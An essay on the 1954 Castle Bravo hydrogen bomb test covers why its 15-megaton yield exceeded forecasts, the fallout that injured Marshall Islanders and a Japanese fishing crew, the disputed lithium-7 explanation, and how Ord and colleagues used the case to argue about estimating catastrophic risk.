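# Castle Bravo and the limits of expert calculation

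## The yield forecast and the test of 1 March 1954

The United States carried out the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands of the central Pacific. The explosion released the energy of about 15 million tons of TNT, while the bomb's designers had forecast about 6 million. It remains the largest nuclear explosion the United States has set off, and its radioactive debris fell on inhabited islands more than a hundred miles away. Writers on catastrophic risk have since cited the test as an example of expert calculation going badly wrong, so it matters exactly what the experts forecast and which forecasts failed.

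### From liquid to solid fuel

Nuclear weapons release energy from the nucleus, the cluster of protons and neutrons at the centre of an atom. They do this through fission, in which a heavy nucleus such as uranium splits into lighter ones, and fusion, in which light nuclei join together. Physicists express the total energy of an explosion, its yield, as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a million tons. Bravo's yield of 15 megatons was about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

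The number of protons in an atom determines its element. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Ordinary hydrogen has one proton and no neutrons, while its isotopes deuterium and tritium have one and two neutrons. Deuterium and tritium fuse with each other more readily than other nuclei do. Tritium is scarce, but it forms when neutrons strike lithium, a light metal with two stable isotopes, lithium-6 (three neutrons) and lithium-7 (four).

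In a thermonuclear explosion, fusion supplies a substantial part of the energy. *Castle Series, 1954* (Martin and Rowland 1982), the Defense Department's account of the test series that included Bravo, identifies the first such explosion as Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton shot in 1952. Mike ran on liquid deuterium, which engineers had to keep extremely cold. The device weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building, according to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a history drawn from task force records, and nobody could have used it as a weapon. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a half-megaton device that a bomber could carry, and the Americans hurried to catch up.

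The Bravo device used lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium that is solid at room temperature and so needs no refrigeration. During the explosion, neutrons make tritium from the lithium. The device weighed about 23,500 pounds, and its lithium was 40 percent lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. The United States had never before tested a hydrogen bomb with this fuel.

### What the designers expected

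The published figures for the forecast differ slightly. The test schedule of February 1954 listed 6 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the New Mexico weapons laboratory where the device originated, now gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, and *Castle Bravo* (2014), a short anniversary history from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives roughly 5 to 6. The differences hardly matter, because the actual yield of 15 megatons was far above all these figures. By one account, J. Carson Mark, who headed theoretical work at Los Alamos, had thought the device might "go big", by which he meant that it might exceed the forecast by up to 20 percent and yield a little over 7 megatons.

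Sources disagree on whether anyone had allowed for a much larger explosion. In *Castle Bravo revisited*, an essay on his nuclear history blog, Wellerstein (2013) calls 6 megatons the *maximum* predicted yield, which would mean the result exceeded the designers' range. Kunkle and Ristvet found a higher limit in the records. On 18 February, eleven days before the shot, the designers sent the task force a radiotelegram giving a most probable yield and a much higher upper limit, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". That limit was as high as 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific task group, had been pressing for an official figure since December. In the meantime he set aircraft distances using a private upper limit that was even higher, a precaution that may have saved lives.

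Kunkle and Ristvet identify the telegram by its file number, while Wellerstein gives no source for his maximum, so their version deserves more weight. In their version the failure is smaller but still substantial. The best estimate was wrong by a factor of 2.5, and the actual yield was at the upper limit of what the designers considered possible. Kunkle and Ristvet report no probability for that limit, so it is unclear whether the designers gave 15 megatons a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance.

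Bravo was the first of six shots in Operation Castle, and the other five help to show how good the forecasters were. The task force revised its forecasts after Bravo. It formally issued the new figures on 14 April, after Romeo and Koon had taken place, but the table's entries for those two shots are still forecasts. All yields in the table are in megatons.

| Shot (1954) | February forecast | Revised forecast | Actual yield | Actual ÷ February | Actual ÷ revised |
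|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1 March | 6 | none | 15 | 2.5 | none |
| Romeo, 27 March | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.75 | 1.4 |
| Koon, 7 April | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Union, 26 April | 3 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.9 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Yankee, 5 May | 8 (another device) | 9.5 | 13.5 | 1.7 (another device) | 1.4 |
| Nectar, 14 May | 1.8 | 1 to 3 | 1.69 | 0.94 | 0.6 to 1.7 |

The 8-megaton forecast for Yankee was for a device that the task force sent home unfired because Bravo's success had made it obsolete. The fair comparison for Yankee's yield is with the 9.5 megatons forecast for the replacement device.

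Two other tests in the series missed their forecasts by a larger factor than Bravo did. Romeo exceeded its February forecast, and Koon fell short by a factor of nine. Koon came from the newer laboratory at Livermore, California. Its forecast range was 0.33 to 3.5 megatons, and its yield was a third of the lower end. The forecasters had raised their estimate for Koon by half after seeing Bravo exceed its forecast. Later analysis attributed Koon's low yield to a design defect.

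Four of the six tests exceeded their forecast yields, but these were not four independent mistakes. Bravo, Romeo, Union and the device fired as Yankee all used lithium deuteride, a new solid fuel, so a single fault in the calculations would have lowered all four forecasts. The usual candidate is the neglect of lithium-7, though two Los Alamos scientists disputed this explanation in 2024. The forecasters did better with other designs. Nectar, which depended mainly on fission, came within 6 percent of its forecast. Ivy Mike had a design figure of 10 megatons, with an outside possibility of 50, and yielded 10.4. But the forecasters could not yet predict how the solid fuel would perform, and even after Bravo their forecasts for Romeo and Yankee were nearly 30 percent too low.

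### The shot and the islands downwind

Joint Task Force 7, a military and civilian organisation of about ten thousand people, ran the test. Major General Percy Clarkson commanded the task force, with Alvin Graves of Los Alamos as scientific director. It fired Bravo at 6:45 in the morning from an artificial islet on the Bikini reef. Within seconds the fireball was more than three miles across. After five minutes the top of the cloud was above 115,000 feet, and after ten minutes its head had spread to 75 miles.

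Bravo was a surface burst, meaning that its fireball touched the ground. The fireball in such a burst sucks up pulverised earth, and radioactive fission products coat the particles, which then come down as fallout. Bravo lifted some ten million tons of coral. Wellerstein explains that it was close to a worst case, because about 10 of the 15 megatons came from fission and coral breaks into grains heavy enough to fall before their radioactivity has had time to decay. The task force knew that firing from a barge in deep water would leave less local fallout, and it used barges for four of the six shots. Bravo had to be fired on land because its measuring instruments needed pipes nearly a mile long.

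The United States had closed a Danger Area of about 335 by 150 miles around the test sites, mainly to keep foreign observers away. To guard against radiation, the planners relied instead on a wedge-shaped sector reaching 500 miles from the shot in the direction the winds would carry the debris. They searched this sector for ships beforehand and did not let it include inhabited islands.

At about ten that morning, white powder began to fall on Rongelap, 125 miles from the shot. It whitened people's hair and the leaves of the coconut trees. Brookings reports that many islanders took it for snow, played in it and ate it. Nobody had given the islanders instructions for such a case, but Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns and told people not to drink the water.

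The task force had an automatic radiation monitor in the path of the fallout, on Rongerik, the next atoll to the east, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. It detected radiation at 1:18 p.m., and by 2:50 the level had exceeded its scale. According to Kunkle and Ristvet's reconstruction, news of the reading reached the command ship at about four o'clock. The commanders doubted it because a cloud-tracking aircraft had reported clean air when it should have been near Rongerik, but its crew had changed their search pattern and never went there. At eight that evening the commanders asked for two survey flights, but the messages sat in the ship's radio room for about twelve hours. By nine, in Kunkle and Ristvet's judgement, the command already had enough information to deduce that both atolls needed evacuation.

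Captain Louis Chrestensen, a radiation monitor, flew to Rongerik on the morning of 2 March, saw his readings and started the first evacuation on his own initiative, taking off the servicemen. Clarkson ordered the evacuation of Rongelap that afternoon. The ship could not get there before dark, and the last of the island's 64 people left late the next morning, nearly 53 hours after the explosion. A fishing party of 18 on neighbouring Ailinginae followed that evening. The 154 people of Utirik, more than 300 miles from the shot, had to wait until 4 March.

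The roentgen measures exposure to gamma rays, and the task force limited its own personnel to 3.9 roentgens in thirteen weeks. Officials put the exposure at about 130 roentgens on Rongelap, 80 for the fishing party, 78 on Rongerik and 17 on Utirik. On Ailuk, an atoll with a listed population of 401, they expected a lifetime dose of just under 20 roentgens and left everyone in place. Two ships were available to evacuate the atoll, which would have cut the dose to about a third. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed people, which equals the sum of the evacuees, the servicemen and the listed population of Ailuk.

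Over the following weeks the people of Rongelap developed skin burns, hair loss and falling blood counts. Doctors advised that they receive no further radiation for at least twelve years. The authorities took them home after three years, to an island with about eight times the normal background radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet reject much of the folklore around Bravo, including the story that the exposure was a deliberate experiment, but they consider it beyond doubt that these people, especially the children, suffered medically.

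The task force was also exposed to radiation. Martin and Rowland list three sailors whose badges read 85 to 95 roentgens and 37 men on two ships who had radiation burns. The average exposure across the force was about 1.7 roentgens.

A Japanese tuna boat, the *Daigo Fukuryu Maru* (*Lucky Dragon No. 5*), was outside the Danger Area, about 85 miles east of the shot, with 23 men aboard. The search aircraft had missed it, and the task force learned of it from the press two weeks later. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Brookings attributes his death to acute radiation poisoning. American doctors in Japan blamed excessive treatment, noting that he had received at least 73 transfusions. But he needed the transfusions because of the exposure, and the doctors worked for the country that had caused it.

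### The fallout forecast

The fallout forecast failed for a reason other than the oversized yield. The yield forecast had come from other people using another model.

The planners assumed that the fallout would come from a cylinder 15 miles wide, rising from the shot to the base of the stratosphere at about 60,000 feet. They thought debris that went higher would stay up, or at least take more than twelve hours to come down, by which time it would be thinly spread and much less radioactive. Ivy Mike seemed to support this, since surveyors had accounted for only about 5 percent of its debris, and the planners assumed the rest had not come down. But Wellerstein (2014) points out in *Castle Bravo at 60* that Mike's fallout had blown north over open sea, where nobody was measuring.

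The forecasters allowed for twelve hours of fallout, though experience suggested six. They also included smaller particles than usual and widened the hazard sector. A Navy laboratory had scaled up the fallout from a small surface shot in Nevada, and its result likewise put the inhabited atolls well clear. None of these precautions corrected the mistaken assumption about the main source of the fallout, which was the head of the cloud. The head was about a hundred miles across and rested on the base of the stratosphere, and grains up to a millimetre in size fell from it within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet show that extending the edge of the pre-shot hazard area by the extra radius of the cloud is enough to bring Rongelap and Rongerik inside it.

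The task force's weather officers objected at the time to the common explanation that the wind had shifted, which Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave the press on 31 March and Wellerstein repeats. In a memorandum of April 1954, Clarkson and Graves put the error in the forecast of the important upper winds at about 10 degrees, which was within the normal range, though in the wrong direction. At the midnight briefing before the shot, the commanders had discussed low-level winds that might blow towards Rongelap and judged them too slow to matter. Photographs support that judgement, since they show the lower part of the cloud hanging over Bikini. Kunkle and Ristvet's account calls for some caution, because Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a Pentagon agency, but a shift in the wind would have given the task force a better excuse than their account does.

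Kunkle and Ristvet think a 6-megaton shot would not have spared the islands, because a cloud's height and shape depend only weakly on yield. They cite Union, a 6.9-megaton shot whose cloud rose to 94,000 feet and spread over 45 miles in ten minutes. They call that not greatly different from Bravo, but this understates the difference, since Bravo's cloud was 75 miles wide at the same age. The doses they tabulate for Rongelap are better evidence that yield was not decisive. Koon, a 0.11-megaton shot on land, would have given a person living there 6 roentgens. Union, with sixty times the yield but fired on a barge and in different winds, would have given 3.4.

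Neither they nor Wellerstein calculate what a 6-megaton Bravo would have done in the same winds. Scaling the Rongelap exposure in proportion to yield gives about 50 roentgens, thirteen times the task force's limit. That falls between the 17 roentgens received on Utirik, where doctors found no acute illness, and the 80 received by the fishing party. The true figure could have been much lower, because the fallout reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet favour puts the inhabited atolls at the very edge of the pattern, where a narrower cloud would have made the most difference. Contamination was very likely at either yield, but how much of the injury came from the extra 9 megatons is unknown.

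## Whether lithium-7 caused the large yield

The usual explanation for Bravo's large yield is that its designers overlooked a reaction of lithium-7. Two Los Alamos scientists, Bates and Chadwick (2024), dispute this in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project and the Quest*. They report that, according to modern calculations, lithium-7 played only a minor part in the explosion. They are probably right, although they have published little of their evidence. The older explanation lasted because much of it is true. Lithium-7 does make tritium, and in early 1954 physicists badly underestimated how readily it does.

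### How lithium makes tritium

The main reactions in a bomb fuelled with lithium deuteride are these, with energies in MeV (millions of electron volts), a unit suited to single nuclei:

- lithium-6 + neutron → tritium + helium + 4.8 MeV
- lithium-7 + neutron → tritium + helium + neutron − 2.5 MeV
- deuterium + tritium → helium + neutron + 17.6 MeV

The fusion of deuterium with tritium releases by far the most energy. Chadwick, Hale and colleagues (2022) describe in *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* how wartime and post-war measurements revealed that the reaction also happens so readily because it has a resonance, an energy at which the two nuclei react much more easily than at others. The resonance makes fusion about a hundred times more likely at the energies that matter in practice.

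The neutron from this fusion carries about 14 of the 17.6 MeV. If it strikes a lithium-6 nucleus, it makes a new tritium nucleus, which can fuse and release another neutron. Each cycle uses one lithium-6 nucleus and one deuterium nucleus and yields 22.4 MeV.

The lithium-7 reaction absorbs about 2.5 MeV, which the neutron must supply. The neutron needs at least about 2.8 MeV to cause the reaction, because some of its energy goes into setting the nucleus in motion. Most neutrons from fission are too slow, but those from deuterium-tritium fusion have more than enough energy.

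Lithium-6 has no such threshold and reacts most readily with slow neutrons. Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a cross section, the effective target area of a nucleus, measured in barns or millibarns (thousandths of a barn). The cross section of lithium-6 is 938 barns for neutrons at room-temperature speeds. At 14 MeV it is so much smaller that lithium-7 makes about ten times as much tritium per atom.

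Lithium-7 has one advantage over lithium-6 as a fuel. Both can produce tritium when struck by a neutron, but lithium-6 absorbs the neutron, whereas lithium-7 releases a slower one that can make a second tritium nucleus from lithium-6. On this account, designers who treated lithium-7 as inert would have forecast too low a yield, because they left out some tritium, the fusion energy from that tritium and the neutrons from that fusion. Those neutrons could also have split uranium, and uranium fission released most of Bravo's energy.

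### What physicists knew before the test

Physicists had known since 1935 that neutrons break lithium-6 into helium and tritium, and by 1942 American scientists were discussing tritium as a fuel for a hydrogen bomb. They learned much later that lithium-7 also produces tritium, because laboratories had few sources of fast neutrons. Bates and Chadwick date serious interest in how lithium reacts with 14 MeV neutrons to 1953.

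In May of that year the physicist Hans Bethe told the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers that lithium-7 "won't work because it doesn't give tritium". The historian Chuck Hansen calls this a stunningly erroneous assumption in *A Hindenburg in the Bomb Bay*, a 1998 conference paper on the change from liquid to solid fuel. By his account, scientists knew that a fast enough neutron could make tritium from lithium-7 but did not expect it to happen often. Los Alamos doubted the isotope so much that it wavered repeatedly over whether to test the device it later fired as Romeo. That device used natural lithium, which is more than 90 percent lithium-7.

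Bethe's remark is the best evidence for the lithium-7 explanation because he made it before the test, when nobody could have shaped it to fit the result. But he made it in a committee nine months before the test, and the forecast may have been based on more careful work.

The published measurements were also too low. In a paper published in the *Physical Review* on 1 March 1954, the day of the test, G. M. Frye of Los Alamos estimated the cross section for making tritium from lithium-7 at 14 MeV as 50 millibarns, about a sixth of today's value of 302. His figure covered only one of several routes by which the reaction can happen. After the Castle tests Los Alamos looked at lithium again, and in July R. G. Thomas put the total at 325 millibarns, give or take 75. Late that year M. E. Wyman confirmed this by experiment. He bombarded a lithium sample with a known number of neutrons, extracted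 the tritium and counted its radioactive decays, which gave about 300 millibarns.

Thomas had worked mainly from existing data. Like the designers' critics, Bates and Chadwick think that by 1954 physicists knew enough about the excited states of lithium-7 to expect it to produce tritium. But a sixfold error in a cross section would not necessarily make the yield forecast wrong by a factor of 2.5, because the effect on the forecast depends on how much of the bomb's energy came from lithium-7.

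### Where the explanation came from

Bates and Chadwick found the lithium-7 explanation in both internal Los Alamos documents and popular histories. They name Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, which quotes the physicist Harold Agnew, and Bruce Tarter's *The American Lab*, an insider's history of Livermore. Hansen gives the same explanation. Toby Ord and two co-authors, writing about catastrophic risk, made the stronger claim that lithium-7 supplied most of the energy.

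Agnew was well placed to know, since he was project engineer for the Romeo device and later directed Los Alamos. He gave Rhodes his account in May 1994, and the transcript is online as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Harold Agnew's Interview (1994)*. Agnew said that Louis Rosen's group had measured lithium with photographic emulsions, which could not detect low-energy reactions. "They missed it entirely," he said, and he gave this as the reason Bravo's yield was so large.

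But Agnew described a different reaction from the usual explanation, in which the incoming neutron knocks a second neutron out of lithium-7 and leaves lithium-6, which then makes tritium in the ordinary way. He was speaking forty years after the test, said he could not remember the names of the shots, and had to ask whether Bravo had yielded fifteen megatons or ten. His testimony is good evidence that people at Los Alamos blamed a wrong cross section, but he did not mention any calculation of how the correct cross section would have changed the forecast.

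They had good reason to believe it. Romeo yielded 11 megatons on natural lithium, which proved that a hydrogen bomb did not need expensive enriched fuel. Hansen notes that, as a result, the United States did not have to build many more isotope-separation plants beyond those already planned. The Castle tests had shown that weapon designers had undervalued natural lithium, which made it easy to credit lithium-7 with Bravo's extra 9 megatons.

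### The arithmetic of 40 percent

A simple calculation seems to confirm the lithium-7 explanation. If the designers counted only the lithium-6, which made up 40 percent of Bravo's lithium, but all the lithium took part, the yield should have been 1/0.4, or 2.5, times the forecast, which is exactly what it was.

The calculation assumes that lithium-7 is as good a fuel as lithium-6, and that the yield rises in strict proportion to the amount of lithium that can react. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Lithium-7 reacts only with fast neutrons, and its reaction absorbs energy, whereas the lithium-6 reaction releases it. A bomb also blows apart before all its fuel has burned, so adding usable fuel does not raise the yield in proportion.

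Fission makes the match even harder to accept. About two-thirds of the energy came from uranium fission, so the fission yield would also have had to be 2.5 times what the designers expected. That could happen if fission increased in exact proportion to fusion. But lithium-7 and uranium compete for the same fast neutrons, and a neutron that has lost energy to lithium-7 may be too slow to split uranium-238, uranium's most common isotope.

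Union and Romeo, two other Castle shots that used the same compound, provide a better test. Hansen gives their planned lithium-6 content, so the same calculation can be checked against their actual yields.

| Shot | Lithium-6 as a share of the lithium | Yield ÷ forecast, according to the sum | Yield ÷ February forecast, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 95% | 1.05 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Bravo | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
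| Romeo | about 7% | about 14 | 2.75 |

By this reasoning, Romeo should have yielded more than 50 megatons, and Union should barely have exceeded its forecast. The calculation is wrong by a factor of about five for Romeo and about two for Union, so its agreement with Bravo's yield looks like a coincidence.

### The modern calculations

Bates and Chadwick rely on calculations with the computer codes that Los Alamos now uses to simulate nuclear explosions. In these calculations, lithium-7 reactions "did not contribute very significantly" to Bravo's yield. Because this result contradicted what they call folklore, they asked Livermore for an independent check. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's own codes on the same problem and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick accept that calculations in the early 1950s treated lithium-7 very crudely, but they deny that this made the forecast too low by a factor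 of two.

They do not explain why lithium-7 mattered so little, but the cross sections they report suggest a possible reason. Lithium-6 has a resonance at 0.24 MeV, where its cross section is about 3.2 barns, roughly ten times that of lithium-7 at 14 MeV. Given the proportions of the two isotopes in Bravo's fuel, a neutron near the resonance was about seven times as likely to make tritium from lithium-6 as a 14 MeV neutron was to make it from lithium-7 over the same distance. Neutrons lose energy quickly when they bounce off light nuclei such as deuterium, so many could have slowed down and reacted with lithium-6 without reacting with lithium-7. This comparison is rough because it ignores the time neutrons take to slow down and the neutrons that escape from the fuel.

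If lithium-7 was not the cause, something else in the calculation was wrong. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the error was in the equations of state, which describe how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature. A hydrogen bomb compresses its fusion fuel before igniting it, and denser fuel burns faster and holds its heat better. If the fuel compressed more than the designers expected, more of it would have burned before the bomb flew apart. Bates and Chadwick offer no calculation to support this. They add that few documents record how Los Alamos resolved the discrepancy at the time, and that the real reason may never be fully understood.

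### How far the evidence goes

The agreement between Los Alamos and Livermore makes a programming error unlikely. A shared mistake is harder to rule out, because both laboratories modelled the same device and presumably used many of the same nuclear measurements.

Outsiders cannot check the work because the detailed report, *Li-7 Cross Sections and the Puzzle of the Castle Bravo Prediction*, is not public. The published paper appeared in *Fusion Science and Technology*'s *Special issue on the Early History of Fusion* (2024), for which Chadwick co-wrote the introduction. It is mostly a history of lithium measurements and discusses Bravo only in the final section. There, Bates and Chadwick don't say how much of the yield came from lithium-7 or how close the modern codes come to 15 megatons. Their abstract calls the lithium-7 explanation "false", but the body says more cautiously that the calculations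 "do not support" it. Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal in 2025 or 2026, but a critic would have little to examine without the detailed report.

The modern codes show what lithium-7 did in the bomb, but not why the forecast was too low. To show that, someone would have to repeat the 1954 calculation with the correct cross section and see how much the answer changed. If the old calculation treated lithium-7 only as a neutron absorber, correcting it might raise the forecast by more than lithium-7's own contribution to the yield. Bates and Chadwick do not mention such a test in their paper.

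The Union test supports their conclusion, and this evidence doesn't depend on secret codes. Only about 5 percent of Union's lithium was lithium-7, so neglecting that isotope could hardly have affected the forecast, but the yield was still about twice what was expected. Hansen credits lithium-7 with the high yields of all the lithium-fuelled devices, but his own figures for Union are evidence against this. Some other error must have made the Union forecast too low, and it could easily have affected Bravo too, since both devices came from the same laboratory and used the same fuel compound and the same type of fission bomb as a trigger. A mistake in the equations of state could explain both low forecasts, because lithium deuteride should compress in much the same way whichever lithium isotope it contains.

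Romeo's result is more ambiguous. The devices with more lithium-7 exceeded their forecasts by larger factors, with Romeo highest on both measures and Union lowest, as expected if lithium-7 made some difference. But if whatever made Union's yield roughly double its forecast had the same effect on the other two, lithium-7 would have to account for only a further factor of about 1.25 in Bravo and 1.4 in Romeo. These factors are rough because the devices differed in design and the forecasts were very uncertain. Before Bravo, the probable range was 1 to 6 megatons for Union and 1.5 to 7 for Romeo.

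Lithium-7 may well have mattered more in Romeo than in Bravo, because Romeo's fuel contained so little lithium-6 that neutrons had fewer other ways to make tritium. But Los Alamos forecast 4 megatons for Romeo while doubting that lithium-7 was any use, so it must have expected much of the energy to come from other reactions. Deuterium also fuses with deuterium, as it did in Ivy Mike, which contained no lithium fuel. Bates and Chadwick have published results only for Bravo. The same calculation for Romeo would show whether Agnew's explanation holds at least for the device he worked on.

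## Toby Ord's argument from Castle Bravo to estimates of catastrophe

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use Bravo in *Probing the Improbable* to illustrate a problem with very small probabilities. They argue that when an expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the figure holds only if the expert's reasoning is sound. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning may be far larger than one in a billion, and then it matters more than the figure itself. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared might destroy the Earth. They chose Bravo as an example because its designers were excellent physicists who knew how much was at stake and still miscalculated.

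### The formula

Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens, and A the event that the expert's argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, and its probability is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that its own argument is sound.

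Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion. Ord and his co-authors assume that the argument behind it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of following. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the reported figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

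The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. It might raise a reported risk of 10 percent to 10.001 percent, which is a negligible change. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire would not justify a second study.

The weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit people have very little idea what value to give it. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in their example would be two in a billion, only double the argument's own estimate. Bravo is evidence that P(not A), the chance that the argument is wrong, can be substantial even when the best physicists make it, but it has no bearing on P(X|not A), which depends on the particular danger.

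### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and his co-authors divide unsound arguments into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, the model that applies the theory to the case may be inadequate, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the relevant bodies, and then calculates their paths. The model could fail because a mass is wrong or because it leaves out a planet. The argument is sound only if all three parts hold, so

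P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Calculation errors include slips like the one that destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their example of a theory error is Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate of the age of the Earth. Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which heat flows through rock to calculate an age of 20 to 40 million years. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. A geologist who left it out today would be making a model error, but in Kelvin's time the theory itself was incomplete.

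Bravo is their example of a model error. By their account, the designers understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction of lithium-7, which then supplied most of the energy. A reviewer in 1954 could in principle have caught this omission, unlike Kelvin's, because physicists knew that the isotope was in the bomb and that fast neutrons could make tritium from it.

Ord and his co-authors describe the physics unreliably. They refer to the "decay" of lithium-7, but lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when a neutron hits it. Most of Bravo's energy came from uranium fission. The example has since spread in several versions. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the collider, takes Bravo from Ord and his co-authors but replaces their reaction with Harold Agnew's, which turns lithium-7 into lithium-6.

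### The calculation on atmospheric ignition

In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, Ord compares the lithium mistake with a wartime calculation with far higher stakes. Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the world. They decided that it could not, and went ahead with Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Ord calls this "a new kind of dilemma for modern science" in a passage quoted by The Irish Times.

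In the summer of 1942, at a meeting Robert Oppenheimer had called in Berkeley, California, to discuss bomb design, Edward Teller raised the fear that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the project, at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. Hans Bethe estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Teller later recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb physicists a separate laboratory.

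The fullest account of the reasoning is a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after Trinity. They compared how fast the air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it, since the reaction can spread only if the gain is faster. Fusing nitrogen nuclei release energy, which heats the surrounding nuclei and can make them fuse too. But the hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays, and air is so transparent to X-rays that this energy escapes.

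Since the true fusion rate was unknown, the three physicists deliberately exaggerated it. They assumed that every reaction released the maximum of 17.7 MeV and, in one version of the calculation, that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they touched. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. One "disquieting feature", in the words of the report's abstract as quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, was that this factor fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6.

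The factor of 1.6, which seems alarmingly small for a question of this importance, applied at a temperature of about 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees. A bomb would have had to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. By the report's estimate, this would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, and at most 1 percent of it would. A kilogram of either metal releases about 17 kilotons when it fissions completely, so 1,500 tonnes would release about 26,000 megatons. That is more than a million times the yield of Trinity, and the 1 percent limit raises the margin to more than a hundred million.

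The hydrogen bomb reduced this margin, since Bravo released several hundred times as much energy as Trinity, but still less than a thousandth of those 26,000 megatons. The report warned that a bomb burning deuterium might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because it would waste less of its energy as radiation. The report relied on a further effect to rule out ignition by very large bombs. In a large fireball, escaping X-rays take energy from the hot electrons they collide with, so energy losses rise as the fireball grows. According to the abstract, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes, this effect makes a chain reaction in air "impossible".

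Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident on the report's last page. They left open a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they called for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

That work supported the 1946 report. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure these reactions, and Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. They put the temperature of air heated by a bomb at a few million degrees, less than a ten-thousandth of the temperature at which the safety factor reached its minimum. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of 1961 did not ignite the air. In 1979, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could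 sustain such a reaction.

One participant in the online discussion *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* argues that the wartime physicists still got the right answer "by accident", from wrong measurements and a model that lacked important processes. This is too harsh on the 1946 report, which used assumptions chosen to overstate the danger. Better measurements later lowered the estimated danger, as they should if the assumptions were cautious. The criticism may be fairer for the calculations available before Trinity, which are less well documented.

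### Compton's three in a million

The probability of three in a million that often appears in accounts of this episode comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. He reportedly told her that he would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. Its safety factor is a ratio of two rates of energy flow, and a ratio of 1.6 does not correspond to any particular chance of disaster.

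Bethe denied that there had been any real risk, calling the fear "absolute nonsense" in a 1991 interview published in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

The formula helps explain the disagreement. If the physicists' argument was sound, ignition was impossible and P(X|A) was zero. The whole risk then came from the second term, the chance that they had made a mistake multiplied by the chance of ignition if they had. Compton's figure makes sense only as a guess at that product. Bethe, who had done some of the calculations, apparently saw no reason to allow for the chance that he had made a mistake.

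### Whether the same physicists made both calculations

The comparison with Bravo would be most damaging if the same people had made both calculations at about the same time and got one wrong. A reply in the comments under *Book review*, a post about *The Precipice* on the blog Bayesian Investor, makes roughly this claim, stating that the group that studied ignition also estimated that lithium-7 "would not ignite".

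The history does not support this. Invention & Technology's *What Edward Teller Did* recounts that at Berkeley in 1942, Konopinski suggested that a fusion bomb might make its own tritium from lithium, and he and Teller did new calculations. But there is no sign that they calculated what lithium-7 would contribute, and Bates and Chadwick date the start of serious interest in such reactions to 1953. Los Alamos made the failed forecast in 1954, for a device that nobody had imagined in 1942.

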